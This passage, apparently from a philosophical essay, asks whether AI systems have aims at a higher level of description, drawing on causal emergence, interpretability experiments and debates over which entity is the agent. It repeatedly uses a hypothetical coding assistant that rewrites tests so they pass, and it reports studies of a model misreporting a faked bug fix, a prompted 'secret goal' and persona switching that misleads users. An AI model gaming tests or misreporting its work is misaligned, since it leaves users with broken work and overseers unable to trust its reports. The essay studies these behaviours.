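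Deciding which situations count as "similar" is harder. The verdict on the pigeon depends on assuming that if the card had not been crimson, it would have been another shade of red. Suppose the trainer has only two cards, one crimson and one blue. If the card had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked. In that case, crimson and red each meet both conditions. List and Menzies accept that the right comparison varies with the context and the discipline. They say that in the higher-level sciences people normally expect a causal claim to hold however the cause is realised. That fairly describes what psychologists and economists do, but choosing the comparison on that basis comes close to assuming the conclusion. For an AI system, someone has to say which alternatives count: the same model with a differently worded request, a slightly different set of weights,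 or a model that another company trained.

A higher-level cause may also depend on exactly how it is realised. An assistant might rewrite tests when the request says "make the tests pass" but repair the program when it says "get the tests passing", even though both requests ask for the same thing. If such a trivial rewording switches the behaviour on and off, an aim that the assistant supposedly has in both cases does not satisfy the first condition. In the subliminal-learning experiments, for instance, a trained preference for wolves mostly disappeared when the researchers removed the model's standing instructions.

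*Difference-Making, Closure, and Exclusion* raises a different objection. Any evidence that every event has a sufficient physical condition also seems to be evidence that every event has a physical *cause*. This assumes the principle that anything sufficient for an effect is a cause of it. List and Menzies have to reject that principle, since they say that the crimson was sufficient for the peck but did not cause it, a claim some people will find odd. Someone who keeps the principle can still say that the redness also caused the peck, in which case higher-level causes exist alongside lower-level ones. An AI system's aims could then explain its behaviour without being the only explanation.

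### Fixed in detail, open at the level of choices

List argues that we mix up two levels if we conclude from a system's fixed rules that it could never have done anything else, and that talk of its choices is therefore empty. A system can be deterministic in detail and indeterministic at a higher level. Suppose a system has four detailed states, where state 1 always leads to state 3 and state 2 always leads to state 4. If we describe it more coarsely, we can call states 1 and 2 "undecided", state 3 "yes" and state 4 "no". From "undecided", the system can go to either "yes" or "no", and nothing else in the coarse description settles which.

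List puts this in terms of what is possible given a state. Only one future is possible given the detailed state, but several may be possible given the coarse one. For a chatbot, the detailed state includes the seed, a starting number from which the software calculates all its supposedly random numbers. With the seed fixed, the assistant could not have left the tests alone. A description of the assistant's instructions and aims leaves out the seed, and at that level the assistant may well have been able to leave the tests alone.

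List's account addresses the obvious objection that the openness is only ignorance. A tossed coin also seems open to anyone who doesn't know its spin, though nobody thinks it has a choice, and a bad enough description can make any clockwork look undetermined. List counts alternatives as real if the best explanation of the system treats it as choosing among them, and having such alternatives is one of his three conditions for free will. The higher level must therefore prove useful on other grounds before the openness counts as real, so the openness can't be what makes it useful.

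The system also does not have to be hard to predict. List dislikes alcohol and always orders something else in restaurants. He is still making a choice, even though his friends can easily predict it.

### Measuring whether the higher level adds anything

Conversely, a system may be random in detail but perfectly regular when someone groups its states. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel built a theory of *causal emergence* on such cases. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) claims that a coarse description of a system can contain more information about causes than a complete one. If he is right, a higher level can explain a system better than the lower one, and we can calculate by how much.

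His measure, effective information, works like a randomised experiment. The experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often and sees which state comes next. The score is

effective information = H(next) − H(next | present)

Here H is uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four equally likely options has two. The first term is the uncertainty about the next state for someone who doesn't know which state the experimenter set. The second is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who does know. The difference is how much knowing the present state reduces uncertainty about the next one, on average.

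In one system with four states, A, B and C each lead to A, B or C with equal probability, and D always stays at D. If the experimenter sets the four states equally often, all four are equally likely to come next, so the first term is 2 bits. The next state is certain after D, but after A, B or C there are three equally likely possibilities, which is 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The system starts in A, B or C three quarters of the time, so the second term is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits. The detailed description therefore scores 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

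A, B and C can also be treated as a single state. The group always leads to itself, and D leads to D. If the experimenter sets the group and D equally often, knowing the present state settles which of two equally likely states comes next, so the grouped description scores 1 bit. That is 0.19 bits more than the detailed description, even though the grouped one leaves out the differences between A, B and C. The gap widens as the group gets larger, because the detailed description's score falls towards zero while the grouped description's stays at 1 bit. In an eight-state version, the detailed description scores only about 0.55 bits.

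Hoel compares the grouping to an error-correcting code. Someone sending messages down a noisy line can get more information through by using fewer signals, so long as the receiver never confuses them. Grouping also produces a gain in deterministic systems, which have no noise, when many states lead to the same result. For a deterministic network of six logic gates, Hoel calculates 2.43 bits for the detailed description and 3 bits for a grouped one. The deterministic case matters for computers because their gates are meant to be completely reliable.

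Aaronson objects that the gain is a "normalization issue". The two scores come from different experiments. When the experimenter sets the four states equally often, he sets the group {A, B, C} three quarters of the time. When he sets the group and D equally often, he sets D half the time, and A, B and C a sixth of the time each. In that second experiment, the uncertainty about the next detailed state is 1.79 bits for someone who doesn't know the present one and 0.79 for someone who does. The detailed description therefore also scores 1 bit. The calculation for the first experiment works out the same way:

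| How often the experimenter sets each state | Detailed description | Grouped description |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D a quarter of the time each | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| A, B and C a sixth each, D half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the top left of the table with the bottom right. Within either row there can be no gain, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out which group it belongs to. The detailed description therefore can't do worse in a fair comparison.

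Hoel anticipated part of the objection in 2016. He suggested that nature itself might push a system into its states with the frequencies that suit the coarse description. That is possible, but as Aaronson says, any other frequencies are possible too. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, gives a better argument for setting the states equally often. It argues that the score then depends only on how the system works and not on what happens to go into it. This is a good reason to use equal frequencies at one level, but it doesn't help in comparing two levels, because equal frequencies for the groups mean unequal frequencies for the states.

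In *A primer on causal emergence* (2021), Hoel replied that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory. Hoel and Renzo Comolatti acknowledged in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) that overall effective information is not higher at the coarse level when states are weighted by how often they actually occur. They argued that causal emergence still appears for some individual transitions and in many other measures of causation.

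In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) mentions the criticism of equal frequencies and bases a new version of the theory on two quantities. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause. Necessity is one minus the probability of the effect when that cause is absent. In the four-state system, the average sufficiency rises from 0.5 in the detailed description to 1 in the grouped one. It rises whatever frequencies one uses, as long as A, B and C come up at all, so this gain does not come from a change of experiment.

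However, it comes largely from a change of question. The detailed description is used to predict exactly which state comes next, while the grouped description is used to predict only whether that state will be D. If both are used for the easier prediction, state A is fully sufficient for the system to stay in the group. But A is not necessary, because B and C also keep it there. With the other three states equally likely, the necessity of A is only one third, while the necessity of the group is 1. A corresponds to crimson in the pigeon example, and the group corresponds to red. After this objection, what remains of Hoel's theory is close to List and Menzies's earlier point that the exact state is too specific to be the cause of the coarse effect.

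The survey also reports a philosophical criticism by Joe Dewhurst, that Hoel has shown only that coarse descriptions make better explanations, not that anything new in the world acts as a cause. But a better explanation is all anyone needs when choosing how to describe an AI system. A practical difficulty is more serious. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* points out that calculating effective information requires knowing both the detailed workings of the system and the right way to group its states. The makers of a language model have a full record of its detailed workings, including every weight, but they don't have the right grouping. With billions of numbers, they can't try every possibility, as Hoel does with eight states.

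### A criterion for a higher level

The table shows a more useful result than the one Hoel was looking for. In each row, the grouped description scores exactly as well as the detailed one, although it leaves out the difference between A, B and C. Someone who knows that the system is in the group can't predict its next state any better by learning that it is in B. The usual way to say this is that the group *screens off* the detail. A shorter description that loses nothing relevant is worth using, even if it never scores higher than the detailed one.

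A usable criterion is that a higher level explains an outcome if knowing the higher-level state lets us predict the outcome, adding the lower-level detail doesn't improve the prediction, and changing the higher-level state changes the outcome. These requirements are worth checking separately because a description can easily meet one and fail another.

Prediction is the easiest test to fake. An engineer could group all the assistant's internal states that lead to rewritten tests and call the group "wanting to cheat". The group would predict rewritten tests perfectly, because the engineer defined it by that result. To be useful, the group needs a definition that someone can apply before seeing the result, and it should predict other things as well.

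Total cholesterol shows how screening off can fail. It predicts heart disease to some extent, but two people with the same total can face very different risks, depending on how much of it is the harmful kind. Knowing the total does not make the breakdown irrelevant, and a treatment that raises total cholesterol could do good or harm. For systems like the four-state one, the exact requirement is that running the detailed system for a step and then grouping the states gives the same result as grouping them first and then applying the coarse rule. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes a relation of this sort as the condition under which the coarse mechanism faithfully represents the detailed one. The four-state grouping meets this condition, but "undecided" does not, because states 1 and 2 lead to different places. Few real systems will meet it exactly, so in practice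 one has to ask how much the detail still improves a prediction and whether anyone cares about the improvement.

A barometer meets the first requirement but fails the third. A falling needle predicts a storm, but pushing the needle up with a finger does not prevent the rain. The price of wheat supports intervention, since a government can raise the price of bread by putting a tariff on imported wheat, without explaining the tariff to any baker. A glider meets all three requirements as long as its path is clear. A player can stop it from reaching a corner of the board by putting a block in its way, without tracking which cells will be live when it arrives. Neither the price nor the glider has beliefs or aims, so a higher level can explain something by itself without describing beliefs and aims.

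For the coding assistant, the higher-level claim would be that it aims at a passing report. If so, it should find other ways to get one when the test files are locked, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The wording of the request and the random seed should make little difference to whether it does this. If the user says that a separate set of hidden tests will decide whether the program passes, the assistant should start repairing the program, because that is now the only way to pass. If it keeps rewriting the visible tests instead, it probably has a habit, and a description of what triggers the habit would explain its behaviour better than a description of its aims.

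## Checking whether language models have a higher level of explanation

Many people would say that the coding assistant has no aims, because a language model just predicts the next token. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. If predicting tokens fully explained what the assistant does, nobody would need to describe it at a higher level.

Part of the slogan is true. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and ordinary software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pre-training, the penalty for each guess is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 0.01 for a probability of 0.99. In reinforcement learning, however, the score no longer depends on matching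 existing text. The model still assigns a probability to every token, but these probabilities predict only what the model is about to write.

The slogan also can't explain why the assistant rewrote the tests instead of repairing the program, since it would have written either one token at a time. By List and Menzies's test, next-token prediction makes no difference to which one it did.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that the slogan is partly true but points out that once a model has tools, predicting tokens can amount to choosing actions. GeneGPT, which connected a language model to online genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions. Models without such tools also predicted tokens, but they scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

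### Two replies to the slogan

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why people who reduce language models to token prediction don't reduce them further, to multiplying numbers. They answer that training rewarded the calculations for predicting tokens, and so gave them that function. But functions can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. They think WD-40's function is still to displace water, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because the company does not seem to have changed the formula for that use. They think language models are like Play-Doh, because their makers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

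That is a good reason to call a chatbot a question answerer, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has aims, since Play-Doh became a toy without acquiring any. This kind of function also comes from what the makers selected for, so we can't use it to show that the system is separate from them.

Their second argument compares the slogan to the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams set out in 1966 and Richard Dawkins popularised in 1976. On that view, natural selection acts only on genes. Grzankowski and colleagues object that some genes spread by being copied more often while disrupting their genome. A biologist who tracks only the competition between genes will miss the selection that holds the genome together. They think the slogan similarly describes how a model assembles a paragraph but leaves out the paragraph's organisation, which the model has learned as a network of associations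 among many tokens.

Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction alone doesn't explain why the first can name pitchers from the 1970s but can't say how to whisk an egg. A defender of the slogan that models "just predict tokens" can reply that the first model learned from text about baseball. That reply is probably correct, but it appeals to something besides prediction, so the slogan must drop the word "just". Still, the reply doesn't appeal to beliefs about baseball, and neither does an explanation based on a network of associations among tokens. They leave open whether models grasp the meaning of what they write.

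Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, distinguishes what a process selected for from how its product works. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about sex, and monks take vows of celibacy. Alexander adds that, according to the theory of predictive coding, the brain itself learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next. A child may learn addition partly because adding helps them predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but nobody concludes from this that the child isn't really adding.

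Neuroscientists dispute how much of the brain predictive coding explains, but the argument works with evolution alone. It shows that a model's training objective doesn't rule out something like thought inside the model. It doesn't support inferring thought from the objective either, because evolution also selected the liver for its contribution to reproduction, and the liver doesn't think. Alexander expects that a model contains something like a picture of the world and that its workings, at the right level, look like ordinary thinking. He may be right, but showing it requires evidence from inside models.

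### A stricter standard

Krakauer and colleagues hold that an impressive ability is not enough for emergence. New, coarser variables must form inside the network, and these must explain the ability while screening off the individual weights. They list five conditions, of which at least some typically hold when a property is emergent:

- **Scaling:** adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organisation that has a shorter description.
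- **Criticality:** the system reorganises rapidly at some point, as water does when it freezes.
- **Compression:** the system itself uses a condensed version of its data.
- **Novel bases:** the system discovers a small "alphabet" of elements from which it can build up the rest.
- **Generalisation:** abilities that come from one task help with different ones.

They acknowledge that all engineered systems screen off detail. A spreadsheet gives the same total whichever transistors carry the numbers, but people don't call this emergent because engineers designed it to work that way. Quartz, by contrast, produces a voltage when squeezed, though nobody designed or selected it to do so.

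Krakauer and colleagues distinguish between knowledge-out and knowledge-in systems. A language model is a knowledge-in system whose training adjusts every weight individually, so training may simply have programmed in an ability. A test score can't show whether this happened, so they conclude that someone has to look inside the network.

How a higher level of explanation arose hardly matters when choosing how to describe a system. An accountant can explain a wrong total in a spreadsheet by a wrong entry, even though engineers deliberately built in that level of description. The origin does matter when deciding whether the system is separate from its makers. A higher level is at least a weak sign of separateness if training produced it without the makers choosing it, but it is no sign if they designed it.

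Krakauer and colleagues find the evidence for emergent abilities in language models provocative but incomplete, and consider emergent intelligence unproven. By intelligence they mean solving many problems with a few compact ideas. In an experiment they describe, monkeys and people learned which arbitrary symbols went together. Both could form a particular pattern of brain activity through trial and error, but people given verbal instructions formed it within minutes. They say nobody has yet demonstrated this in a language model. They say people's compact ideas include folk psychology, the everyday practice of predicting what others will do from their beliefs and desires.

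An agent can be very inefficient, though efficiency is a reasonable requirement for intelligence. A chess program that examines a million positions to find a move a master sees at once may still be trying to win.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the abilities of neural networks really are emergent. He uses Bedau's concept of weak emergence, meaning that nobody can work out what a network will be able to do from its individual neurons without training it. He cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about one ten-billionth can affect the trained network as much as replacing all the starting weights. He also cites "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly starts getting them right. He takes this as a transition from memorising to understanding.

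This makes a plausible case for weak emergence, but a network could be weakly emergent and still have no useful higher-level description, like the R-pentomino. Havlík also holds that the abilities of the whole network can't be derived from a detailed account of its neurons, even in principle. That seems too strong, because researchers have begun to explain particular abilities by finding structures larger than a single neuron but smaller than the whole network.

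### Reading a model and changing it

These researchers work mostly with activations, the numbers that a network calculates while it processes a text. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input. If a simple formula can recover some fact from the activations, they contain that fact. To learn whether the model uses the fact, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

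In a study that first appeared in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that they could read the state of the board from its activations. When they altered the activations to flip a disc, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position. The state of 64 squares is a much smaller description than the network's full activity. But Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that this internal board produces the predictions, and they mention a later study that found a large "bag of heuristics" instead. If the later study is right, the board may help researchers describe the model without being what produces its predictions.

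In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that they could read the locations of places and the dates of historical events from a language model's activations. Two coordinates per city is a very compact description. But their main result doesn't show whether the model uses these locations when it answers questions about geography.

In September 2025, Krakauer and colleagues wrote that relatively little was known about such compact structures in language models. The following month, Anthropic posted a detailed study of one, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which investigates how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model receives only numbers that stand for tokens and can't see the margin as a person would, so it has to estimate how many characters are already on the line, compare that with the width of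 earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. It could do this at every width the researchers tried, from 15 to 150 characters.

The researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation among them. Each position on the curve represents a character count, like a mark on a coiled tape measure. Later parts of the network rotate this curve against a similar one for the line width to estimate how much room is left on the line.

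In one test with a 42-character line, the researchers changed whether the model broke the line by replacing only the activations in those six dimensions with the average for a different character count. Removing the dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens. So a single quantity, the character count, predicts the line break and can be used to change it. The count screens off the rest only roughly, because formulas for estimating it from an early layer were typically off by about five characters.

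This small description was hard to find. An early attempt made little progress because the researchers were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They did better after an automatic method split the activations into "features", patterns that each tend to accompany something recognisable in the text. Ten features tracked the character count, and the researchers could replace them with one curve because they already knew they were looking for a number. Gurnee and colleagues expect this kind of simplification to be much harder for concepts that don't fit on a scale, which presumably include most beliefs and goals. *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs*, a follow-up study of openly available models, reports that automatically generated labels for features often miss what the features do in counting.

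Circuit tracing draws a graph of how a model reached one answer. Each point is a feature, and each line shows how much one feature strengthens or weakens another. Researchers can check the graph by suppressing a feature and seeing whether the answer changes as expected. For line breaks, the graph led to a simple account, but the results are generally much more complicated. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic's researchers as saying that a faithful description of a model's mechanisms apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", and they compare its logic to a Rube Goldberg machine.

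A graph like that may explain one answer very well, but it is hardly a smaller description, and a different prompt needs a new graph. But the size of the graph doesn't prove that no shorter description exists. A complete record of which cells affect which as a glider crosses the board would also be enormous, even though the glider's motion can be described briefly.

### Concepts that a model uses without writing them

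*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), another paper from Anthropic, looks for a compact description that works across many tasks. The method gives every token in the vocabulary a score at each layer of the network. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is

scores = W J h

Here h stands for the activations at that layer. J is the average effect that a small change in h has on the final layer's activations, both at that point in the text and later, measured over a thousand texts. W is the table the model uses to turn final activations into scores for tokens. A high score for "spider" means that activations like these generally make the model more likely to write "spider" at that point or later, even if it never does so in this text.

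Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it scores highly in the middle layers. When researchers swapped the "spider" part of the activations for the "ant" part, the answer became "6". Across 50 prompts of this kind, these swaps produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent of the time in two larger models. They took effect at an earlier layer than swapping the answers directly, so they probably did not work just by inserting the new answer along with the new animal.

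A higher-level cause should also have consistent effects on different tasks. In one example, exchanging "France" for "China" correctly changed the model's answers about the country's capital, main language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question, the exchange worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept had already scored poorly.

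The description is smaller. About 25 tokens are typically active in the middle layers, and together they account for at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations. In another set of 90 two-step questions, the researchers split the model's representation of the unspoken concept into a small part that such tokens could express and a much larger remainder. Swapping the small part redirected 61 percent of the answers, while swapping the remainder redirected 28 percent, which fell to 6 percent when the researchers held the small part fixed. For these questions, the small part comes close to screening off the rest.

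It doesn't do so for every task. After a model had read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked to name a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Something similar happened with line breaks. When the researchers replaced character counts in the forties with counts in the sixties, the model's answer to a direct question about a line's length went from 46 to 65, but it kept breaking lines in the same place.

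That weakens Alexander's case, because his evidence for what goes on inside a model is the line-break study. Line breaking does involve an elaborate internal mechanism, not just a lookup of which token usually comes next. But the mechanism may be more like keeping one's balance than thinking about a problem. The researchers also can't say in advance which tasks will depend on the concepts they can read. Someone who used those concepts to predict a model's behaviour would do well on some questions and badly on others, without knowing which.

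### From concepts to beliefs and goals

A list of active concepts isn't enough to identify a belief. The method mostly finds concepts with one-token names, and it doesn't show how they fit together. "Dog", "man" and "bites" would be active whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. The same problem applies to goals. If "pass" and "tests" were active in the coding assistant, it might be trying to make the tests pass, expecting them to pass, or only keeping track of the user's request.

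Some experiments in *Verbalizable Representations* bear more directly on goals. In one, a model had to choose between A and B after reading that its last choice had made it either happy or sad. Representations of words for repeating became active after a happy outcome, and those for switching after a sad one. Swapping these representations reversed the choice. This shows that the model used a concept to make the decision, although the prompt had named both strategies and instructed the model to consider them.

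In another experiment, the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state its ethical principles if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They then gave it records of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and faked one by editing the code, and asked it for a progress report without interrupting it. Its reports scored an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 (openly admitting the fake) to 1 (presenting it as real), compared with 0.25 before the training. When the researchers removed the parts of the model's activations that corresponded to 176 words such as "honest" and "ethical", the score rose to 0.22. The same removal made no difference to the model without the training.

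Those concepts therefore affected whether the trained model admitted the fraud. In a second test, involving hidden instructions to deceive users, removing a similar set of words undid only part of the improvement, so the trained behaviour did not depend entirely on them. Outsiders can't repeat either experiment on the same model because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights.

In a similar experiment on the coding assistant, researchers would look for concepts that are active inside the model when it rewrites tests, and then replace one with another, such as "pass" with "correct". If the assistant then started repairing programs instead, however the user worded the request, that would support the claim that it had been aiming to make the tests pass.

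## Choosing which thing would be the agent

"The coding assistant" can refer to several things. Its makers have one set of weights, and thousands of users may be running copies of it at once. Every copy writes in the voice of the same polite helper. The software around it may save notes between sessions, and some users put several copies to work on one project. Anyone who thinks the assistant aims to make the tests pass has to say which of these has the aim.

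| Candidate | How long it lasts | What it remembers | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Until nobody keeps a copy | What training left in them, and nothing from any conversation | Further training |
| One instance | One conversation or task | The text of that conversation | Each new message |
| The persona | As long as some model can produce it | Whatever the current conversation contains | Training, or a conversation that draws out another character |
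| The model with its tools and memory | As long as somebody runs the software and keeps the files | Saved notes as well as the conversation | Edited notes, new tools or a new model |
| A group of instances | Until the joint task ends | Whatever its members record for one another | New members, or new rules for working together |

### The weights and the running copies

Training directly shapes the weights, but they do nothing until somebody runs them. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report three reasons why the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the view that we talk to the model itself: it is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it stays the same throughout a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. For example, the same weights may help one student argue for a tax while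 helping another argue against it.

The hardware is no better a candidate, because a company may compute one reply in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine handles many other conversations at once. Philosophers therefore speak of a *virtual instance*, the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this to the shopping cart on a retail website. Machines around the world maintain the cart, but the customer can still put a kettle in it and find the kettle there later.

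Some services also switch models mid-conversation, for instance from a standard model to a slower reasoning model. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, therefore identifies the thing we talk to with a *thread*, a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the previous one. He calls the thread a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which avoids assuming that it has a genuine mind. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he wants a candidate that really processes the messages, persists through the conversation, appears to have coherent beliefs and desires, actually has those beliefs and desires, and forms a single system.

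Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks nothing persists in this way. The model starts a new run for each token. Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of the conversation to the next, and that this is too little to make a lasting individual.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model stores intermediate results for every token it reads and uses them later. For example, when Llama 3 70B makes its prediction at the 101st token, it uses 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of the information these links carry resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude wrote the first word of the line, and the line ended in "rabbit".

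This reply doesn't fully answer Birch. When a conversation moves to another machine, the new machine usually recomputes the stored results from the transcript, and they come out almost identical. So the transcript and the weights contain everything that connects the steps, as Birch says. But that connection isn't thin, because the two together are enough to restore a plan that nobody has written down. A different model taking over halfway through the line might plan a different rhyme. For that reason, Beckmann and Butlin count a change of model as a change of mind, whereas Chalmers's thread continues through it.

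### Simulators and their characters

In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed that a language model simulates characters and is not itself one of them. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds developed the idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). If a text introduces a helpful assistant and includes a user's question, a pre-trained model will probably continue it with what such an assistant would say. The model can play a jealous lover just as well, because its training text contains many of them.

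On this view, the simulator has no beliefs, goals or agency of its own. A user who coaxes threats out of a chatbot has shown only that the model can also play characters who make threats, and has not exposed its true self. The characters can appear to have beliefs and goals, but Shanahan and colleagues call this "role-play all the way down" and don't take those beliefs and goals literally either.

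Shanahan and colleagues think a model is not committed to playing one particular character, and that the conversation gradually narrows the range. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. Suppose the guesser gives up and the chatbot says it was thinking of a teapot. If the guesser regenerates that reply, the chatbot may say a candle instead, provided a candle also fits every earlier answer. Shanahan and colleagues add that a chatbot could easily commit to an object by writing it down in hidden notes. Many current systems write notes before they answer, so the example fits them less well.

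Shanahan and colleagues also ask what a chatbot would protect if it were playing a character that wanted to survive. It might try to save particular servers, the process that runs every current conversation, a single conversation, or a saved copy of that conversation to restart later. A chatbot's statements about what it is may be part of the role, so they are poor evidence for choosing a candidate.

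Their analysis concerns models that have only been pre-trained. They say the effect of reinforcement learning is unclear and that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down. They also accept that the difference between playing an agent and being one begins to look moot once the system can send email or spend money.

### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all of Anthropic, keep the distinction between model and character in *The Persona Selection Model*, but use the character to explain behaviour. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On their view, the way to predict what a chatbot will do is to ask what the Assistant believes and wants, as a reader might ask about a character in a novel.

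In one example, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. The researchers find it extremely implausible that its training encouraged this goal. But machines that want paperclips are common in stories about AI takeover, so the model seems to have filled in a goal that fit the character of an AI with a secret.

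Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of a chatbot's agency belongs to the Assistant character. At one extreme, the network could be like an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own goals. At the other, it could be like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. In between, it may contain a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play.

That intermediate possibility is a problem for anyone who looks only at characters. Suppose the makers train a model to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and have her lie. Or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked, so neither character lies, but the system still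 misleads the user.

In another experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. Heads meant solving a simple probability problem, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The model completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time, even though the words belonged to the user, not the Assistant. Over many versions of the test, the model with only pre-training typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. The network may have preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences may have influenced other text. Marks and colleagues think results like this do little to settle the matter.

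Marks and colleagues give reasons to expect that most of the agency lies in the character. Training is likely to reuse a network's existing ability to model people instead of building a new kind of agent from nothing. But they acknowledge that programs like AlphaGo Zero learned to pursue a goal without modelling a character. As companies do more reinforcement learning, the character may explain less of what their systems do, although Marks and colleagues did not notice this during 2025.

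Some evidence also suggests that personas correspond to something inside a model. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which Lu and colleagues had three openly available models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded their average activations in each. In one model, four dimensions out of about four thousand captured 70 percent of the variation among the roles, while in another it took nineteen. Teachers and librarians were at one end of the main dimension, and ghosts and demons were at the other. These measurements make it easier to tell when a model has moved away from its usual character, but they don't show exactly where one character stops and the next begins.

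### Counting the agents in one conversation

The differences between these views are easiest to see in a single case. Suppose a user talks to a chatbot all evening, and the service switches models once. Near the end, after the user has asked many questions about its inner life, the second model stops sounding like an assistant and insists that it is conscious. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Chalmers as saying that he has received hundreds of emails from people after long exchanges with a language model. Many of the emails describe a character of this kind, which Chalmers calls Aura.

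By Chalmers's count, the user talked to one thing all evening, because there was one thread. Counting virtual instances gives two, one for each model. If every persona within an instance counts separately, there were three: the first model's assistant, the second model's assistant and Aura. Beckmann and Butlin also consider identifying a persona with the mechanisms that produce it in a given model. This also gives three, but the same Aura may be talking to other users too. Birch would say none of these lasted the evening. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) defend the opposite view, that a character can be a continuous mind even when several models take turns producing it.

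Beckmann and Butlin compare Aura's appearance to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. People said he was no longer Gage, but hardly anyone thinks a second man took his place. Aura can also draw on the whole conversation before it appeared, so if it is a new individual, it started out with someone else's memories.

Someone who wants to explain a system's behaviour doesn't need a single correct count of agents. If a chatbot keeps a promise it made earlier in a conversation, the thread explains this, because the promise is in the transcript. If the chatbot is polite to a million strangers, no single conversation can explain that, and the persona explains it better. Congdon objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out experience. That objection is fair if the question is whether Aura can suffer,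 but it matters little for predicting what Aura will write next.

### The model with its tools and memory

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the software that runs a model's tools and keeps track of its task the *harness*. In their definition, an agentic language model is the model and the harness together.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that such a combination can have beliefs and desires even if the model alone can't form memories or carry out long-term plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town from 2023. Each resident had a written life story and a growing file of observations and plans, and the software used a language model to work out what the resident should do next. One resident, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting everyone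 and asking what activities they would like.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidates for a resident's beliefs and desires are the sentences in its file. If somebody had deleted the sentence about the party at the start, the resident would presumably have spent the day differently, even though the model's weights would have been the same. That difference can't be a change in the model, so the agent, if there is one, must include the file.

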